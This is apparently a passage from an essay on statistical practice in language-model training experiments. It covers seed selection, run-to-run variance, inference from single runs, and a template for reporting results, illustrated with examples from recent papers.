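If an intervention has no effect, a researcher who tests ten treated models under ten prompts and reports the best combination would still find, on average, an improvement of nearly 14 points. A team can unintentionally make the same kind of selection, without counting its attempts, by adjusting the prompt until the results look good.

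Ning and colleagues measured how much of a selected program's advantage remains when the same idea is implemented again. They chose the idea whose five programs had the best average, kept its highest-scoring program and tested it on new data. It beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 accuracy points in one version of the experiment and 0.80 in the other. New programs written for the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks produced much of the gap. Without the most influential task, it falls from 0.38 to 0.20 in the first version and from 0.45 to 0.14 in the second. Since the final test used new data, the selected programs really were better, but most of their advantage came from the particular program rather than the idea.

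Choosing the best seed can by itself improve results enough to look like progress. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) cites earlier work in which tuning the seed improved validation performance by 7% over previously published results.

### When nobody can repeat the training run

The strongest objection to this planning is that a developer can't train a frontier model even twice just to measure the variance between runs. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that independent repetition is uncommon even in comparisons of pretraining methods at 1 to 8 billion parameters. It used three seeds for almost all of its own pretraining comparisons, up to 3.1 billion parameters. In one configuration with 1.3 billion parameters, training broke down with one of the three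 seeds, so a team with a single run would have seen either a success or a failure and taken it as typical.

Repeated runs can't be a condition for publishing, but a single run is no more informative about a method when a second is too expensive. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), training a model on its own majority-vote answers changed its accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points across three seeds. A team that had the budget for only the first run would have reported an improvement.

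A single run still supports claims about the model it produced, and it can also support a claim about the method if the effect is large enough. Let S be the item-only standard error. With one run per arm, an observed effect Δ differs significantly from zero, for the prompt tested, as long as the standard deviation between repetitions of the training procedure is below

√(((Δ/1.96)² − S²) / 2)

For an effect of 10 points and an S of 3.8, the limit is 2.4 points, which is less than the 5 points that datasets and runs produce together in the invented study. For an effect of 30 points, the limit is 10.5 points. Readers can compare the limit with the spreads measured in other studies to judge whether chance could plausibly explain the effect. If the control arm is the original model, the calculation omits the division by 2, so the limits are higher.

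Developers can often repeat part of the training process. Chang and colleagues used about 4% of their combined pretraining and post-training compute for post-training, so a team testing an intervention at that stage could repeat post-training several times from one pretrained model. The results would apply only to that base model. If the intervention is part of pretraining, the team can repeat the whole comparison on small models and use the single large run to check that the effect has the expected direction and rough size.

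An honest report of one run per arm would give the number of runs and datasets in the same sentence as the result. It would state that the interval covers new items for these two models, and give the largest standard deviation between runs at which the conclusion still holds. It would also avoid explaining small differences. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, for example, don't explain a 6.9-point drop in accuracy that they measured in a single run. They mark it differently in their chart and say they are disclosing it rather than interpreting it.

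### What to report

The template below is filled in for the $4,200 plan.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Training on data from this procedure lowers this base model's rate of bad answers |
| What varied, with the number of levels | Six datasets per arm, two runs on each with new starting weights and data order, 16 prompts, 800 items |
| What stayed fixed | Base model, generating model and its prompt, training settings, judge |
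| Unit of analysis | The dataset, using the average of its two runs (six values per arm) |
| Every run's score | All 12 scores for each arm, including runs that failed |
| Selection | How many runs the team started, and any rule for choosing or excluding some |

The unit of analysis is the dataset because two runs on the same examples are not independent. The interval must also include the variance across prompts and items, because the six averages in an arm share the same ones.

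Several recent papers already do some of this. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* states that its five seeds change the adapter's starting weights and the data order but not the generated dataset. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) names the training run as its unit of analysis, lists the results that rest on a single run, and treats several checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run. *DISCOVER* (2026) fixed its additional seeds in advance, reports every run launched, and gives separate intervals over runs and over items.

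Error bars also need a label stating their type. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) clearly labels its bars as one standard deviation over three seeds that change the data order and the sample of examples. A reader who mistakes such a bar for a 95% interval would be far too confident, because the 95% interval for an average of three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side. If a paper lists every run's score, readers can compute whichever interval they need.
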